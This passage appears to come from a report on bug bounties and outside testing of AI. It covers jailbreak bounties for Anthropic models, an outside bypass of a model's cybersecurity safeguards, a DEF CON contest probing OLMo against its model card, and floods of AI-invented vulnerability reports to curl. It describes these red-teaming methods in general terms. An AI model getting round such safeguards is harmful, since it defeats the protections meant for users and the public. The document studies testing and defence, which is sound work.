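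A footnote in the same paper gives the closest comparison between the bounty and other testers, and the bounty did worse. On the third version in the table, bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and much effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't identify these experts, who may also have come from outside Anthropic. Their success supports relying on expertise and good tools more than on large numbers of testers. It also shows that a universal jailbreak may exist even when a bounty doesn't find one.

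### What Anthropic and HackerOne run now

In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its old disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent hackers to a new one, the Anthropic Bug Bounty. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) reports that this bounty began privately and opened to the public on 7 May. The bounty is probably meant for security flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems, since the programme it replaced excluded red teaming of models and directed jailbreak reports to a separate address.

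Anthropic started a bounty for jailbreaks that summer, after suspending Claude Fable 5 for all users. The US government had put export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release, because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. The suspension lasted until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaw was minor, because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and says that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Outsiders found the flaw, as Mickos would have expected, but they worked for a large technology company and not through a bounty.

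Anthropic then opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Deciding which reports matter is still difficult. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

To make such judgements more consistent, Anthropic and several of its partners have drafted a severity scale. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The number of tasks, or universality, was the main target of the weapons bounties but is now one of four measures. That makes sense for cybersecurity, where an attacker can do great damage with a single serious vulnerability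 in widely used software, without needing help on ten further steps. Under the draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on.

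## How the argument was received and how it has fared

Supporters and critics of outside testing for AI mostly argued about the method rather than Mickos, who had said little on the subject. Martell, a US government official, had already backed the idea in 2023, when he appealed for hackers at DEF CON.

### Support for outside testing

In a survey that HackerOne published in 2024, 67% of security professionals said external, unbiased review was the most effective way to reduce the risks of AI, according to Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024). This result supports using outside reviewers but not necessarily crowds of them, since a single consulting firm can also carry out an external review.

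HackerOne staff then joined specialists in machine learning, law and policy in writing the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Cohen and Sherrets summarise its case in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. They say that outsiders with varied expertise often find what developers close to a system miss. This is Mickos's premise about familiarity, which he had left out of his letter on AI. Cohen and Sherrets attribute the claim to workshop participants and give no measurements.

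The paper also covers obstacles that Mickos did not discuss. AI companies' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a well-meaning tester may be breaking them. The paper therefore calls for legal protection for such testers and for a standard form of flaw report. It also suggests a central hub for sharing reports, because a flaw in one company's model may exist in another's. A bounty does not warn those other companies if its reports go only to the company paying for it.

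### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Sven Cattell, who founded DEF CON's AI Village, has called red teaming "B.S." According to Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, he objects that the procedures for dealing with flaws in models are flawed. When DEF CON met in August 2024, there was no established way to report a model's unexpected behaviour and no public database of such problems, though software has had both for decades.

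The AI Village tried to improve matters with a contest at that conference. A bad answer from a chatbot proves little unless somebody has written down how the chatbot should behave, so the village gave entrants OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with its model card, which describes the model's strengths and weaknesses. Entrants had to find flaws that the card didn't mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission described the contest for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

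Some of the card's claims were statistical, for example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. One toxic answer doesn't contradict that claim. If the true refusal rate were 90%, a tester would see about two failures in 20 attempts. But a model that refused exactly 95% would also produce two or more failures about 26% of the time. In 200 attempts, the tester would see about 20 failures, and the 95% model would have less than a 1% chance of producing 20 or more. On the second day, the organisers added a higher tier of prizes for substantial flaws that entrants could support with hundreds of samples.

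The winner noticed that OLMo's model card didn't mention legal advice, then asked OLMo about laws that don't exist and got made-up summaries of them. The judges asked for 20 different prompts before giving the award, and the finding led to a new warning on the card. This fits Mickos's argument quite well, because the winner succeeded mainly by thinking of a harmful use that the card didn't cover.

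The contest also showed that a varied crowd's findings can be hard to judge. The winner's first successful report had relied on Japanese and Korean, and the organisers then required entries in English because the judges struggled to grade entries in other languages. A tester with an unusual language or profession is useful to a company only if somebody there can judge the findings. The winner concluded that evaluating legal advice, for instance, would take a panel of lawyers.

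Cattell himself thinks outsiders are necessary. He wrote that a small team, whether at Microsoft, Stanford or a government body, will always fail to think of some use of a model, and he warned of "unknown unknowns", the same phrase Mickos had used about software. A crowd will miss some uses too, so he wants lasting arrangements for disclosing, sharing and fixing flaws. HackerOne's engagements provide only part of that, because they last 15 or 30 days and their results stay private.

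### Machines as bug hunters

Most of the evidence on whether machines can replace hackers concerns software, where Mickos had made his boldest claims. In 2015 he said that machines would never detect certain flaws, and in 2024 that humans stand a level above AI. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that a tool built by the company XBOW has since become the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. The ranking is hard to reconcile with a general claim that humans are a level above AI, though it doesn't prove that the tool finds the hardest flaws, since a program can work on many targets at once.

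Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, warned against trusting language models when they report a vulnerability. He proposed deterministic validation, in which an ordinary program, rather than a human reviewer, checks whether the attack worked. So AI's unreliability doesn't by itself show that a human must always be in the loop, at least for flaws that a program can confirm. Such a check is harder to write for an offensive picture or bad advice, so people may be needed for longer there. Even so, Anthropic's automatic grader made few mistakes in the open challenge of 2025.

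Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, still thinks that finding vulnerabilities takes people. But according to The Stack, a technology news site, she also told security researchers that they would have to fight to stay in the loop, which suggests that machines may be able to do the work without them.

### The flood of reports

Mickos's promise that hackers would not swamp companies with false positives has fared badly. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the case in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier blog posts. From 2019 curl ran a bounty on HackerOne that paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in flaws that AI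 had invented. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping that removing the reward would reduce the number of nonsense reports.

curl was an extreme case at that point. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures showing that reports to comparable projects, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year.

In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and was soon receiving reports at twice the 2025 rate, but this time most of them were accurate. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that worthless AI reports had practically disappeared since spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. The change came so soon after the bounty ended that no one can tell how much was due to removing the money and how much to better models. But curl has not needed to pay people to keep looking for flaws.

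Accurate reports were a burden too. Stenberg says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each one takes hours or days to deal with, and that better reports take longer. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, according to the Russian-language news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Since 26 October it has asked people to post minor vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that more people will then help to assess and fix them, which would apply Linus's law to sorting reports instead of finding flaws.

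The false positive rate of these reports depends on whether ordinary bugs count as successes or only vulnerabilities do. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was wrong about 9% of the time if any real bug counts, and 89% of the time if only vulnerabilities do. The 89% figure matters more to a company running a bounty, because it pays for vulnerabilities.

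The share of useful reports has held up better on HackerOne as a whole. In April 2026 HackerOne said that submissions had grown 76% in a year and that it had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, much the same share as before. Some of the rest were presumably duplicates or harmless bugs rather than false alarms. Even with a steady share, more reports mean more work. A company that used to receive 100 reports, 25 of them exploitable, would now receive 176, of which 44 would be exploitable and 132 would not.

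Elastic, a software company with a bounty on HackerOne, says that its analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up dismissing, and that the ratio of useful reports to noise fell in 2026. Casey Ellis, the founder of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, estimates in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) that useful reports and noise have both grown tenfold.

HackerOne has responded partly by automating triage. Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's triage, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier. Hackers must now verify their identity before submitting to a bounty, and AI agents process close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam and duplicates. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases. A closed report goes back to a person if the hacker comments on it, and customers can reopen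 it. Otherwise, HackerOne may now reject a report without a human reviewing it.

### New rules for bounties

GitHub, which also receives reports through HackerOne, announced in July that it would cut the rewards in its public bounty and pay much more to an invited group of hackers (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public bounty | Invited hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
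| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's new public rewards are at or below the bottom of the old ranges, according to the figures in TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Hackers qualify for the invited group with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four submissions to build one.

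Four attempts should be enough for a careful newcomer to submit a valid report. If a quarter of a hacker's reports are valid, which is roughly HackerOne's average, the chance of at least one valid report in four is about 68%. At the 5% rate that curl saw in 2025, the chance is about 19%. The rule therefore filters out many invalid reports, though it will also stop a few people who would have found something on their fifth try. GitHub still wants outside hackers to take part, but it no longer assumes that having more of them is better.

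GitHub has applied similar filtering to AI findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT. It can pay $100,000 for exceptional ones, or as much as $172,000 with bonuses, which depend partly on the quality of the report and the hacker's loyalty to the programme. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI is also planning an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers.

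OpenAI offers rewards to outsiders who find security flaws in its software, even though its engineers already use some of the world's strongest models to look for them. It evidently expects outsiders to find things that its staff and models miss. This is good evidence for Mickos's original argument, but weaker evidence for his extension of it to AI, because the rewards don't cover harmful answers from OpenAI's models.

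### Sprague's reply

Sprague defended testing by crowds of hackers in her July 2026 article and in a November interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. She conceded in July that AI finds familiar kinds of flaw cheaply and that, once somebody has discovered one flaw, it can search a whole codebase for similar ones in minutes. But she objects to relying on the same few models for everything. If one model writes, reviews and approves code, the bugs it misses will go undetected. If a whole industry uses the same models, everyone has the same blind spots, and capable attackers will look for them. She therefore wants the review to come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

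Only the last of those has to be a person, and curl's experience suggests that the others can help a lot. In May 2026 Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026), which sells its own AI tool for finding flaws, says this set off a wave of further research that led to a curl release with a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE's tool found six. Sprague is right that one strong model can miss a great deal, but at least some of the variety that made up for it came from other AI tools.

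It is also unclear how varied the crowd still is. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, the most advanced available. Lee reports more duplicates where a bounty covers open-source code, because several people run AI scanners on the same files.

In the simple model of blind spots, a few testers with unusual methods help more than hundreds of additional testers who use the same AI tool. If 200 testers all share the blind spot of a common AI tool, their chance of finding a flaw is 49%, and doubling their number raises it only to 50%. If 20 of the 200 work in their own way instead, with the same average ability, the chance rises to about 58%.

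Sprague's evidence that people remain in demand is mainly financial. She wrote in July that payouts would have fallen if AI were displacing researchers, but hackers earned over $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, up more than 25% from a year earlier. However, submissions had grown 76% in the year to March. If they grew at that rate throughout the half-year, the average payout per report fell by about 29%. Presumably, most of the money also went to people who use AI, so the total doesn't show how much of the work was human.

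In the November interview she said that people's advantage over AI lay mostly in judgement. They are better at working out what a flaw means for a particular organisation, and at finding weaknesses that depend on how a business operates, such as a refund process open to abuse. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of researchers, 72% named these business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said they had moved towards more complex bugs because of AI. She would not predict how long the advantage will last. Asked whether the crowd was becoming a legacy approach, she said that AI makes it stronger but reduces the value of routine findings. She also said that the number of bounties covering AI systems had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%.

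Sprague relies most on Mickos's premise about complementary skills. She also keeps his point that familiarity biases a reviewer, but applies it to a model checking its own work instead of a long-serving employee. Her equivalent of his "unknown unknowns" is the business logic flaws that she says no scanner understands.

Sprague has dropped Mickos's promise about false positives. In the McKinsey interview in spring 2026 she said that the extra reports were not just noise, but by July she was writing that low-quality submissions "climb fast" and that some programmes were overwhelmed by them. She now regards the attention of the people doing triage as the scarce resource, so a "nearly unlimited" supply of hackers is no longer much of an advantage. Mickos placed humans a level above AI, but Sprague recommends using both and claims only that people are still better at certain things. Her examples,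 like his, come from ordinary software.
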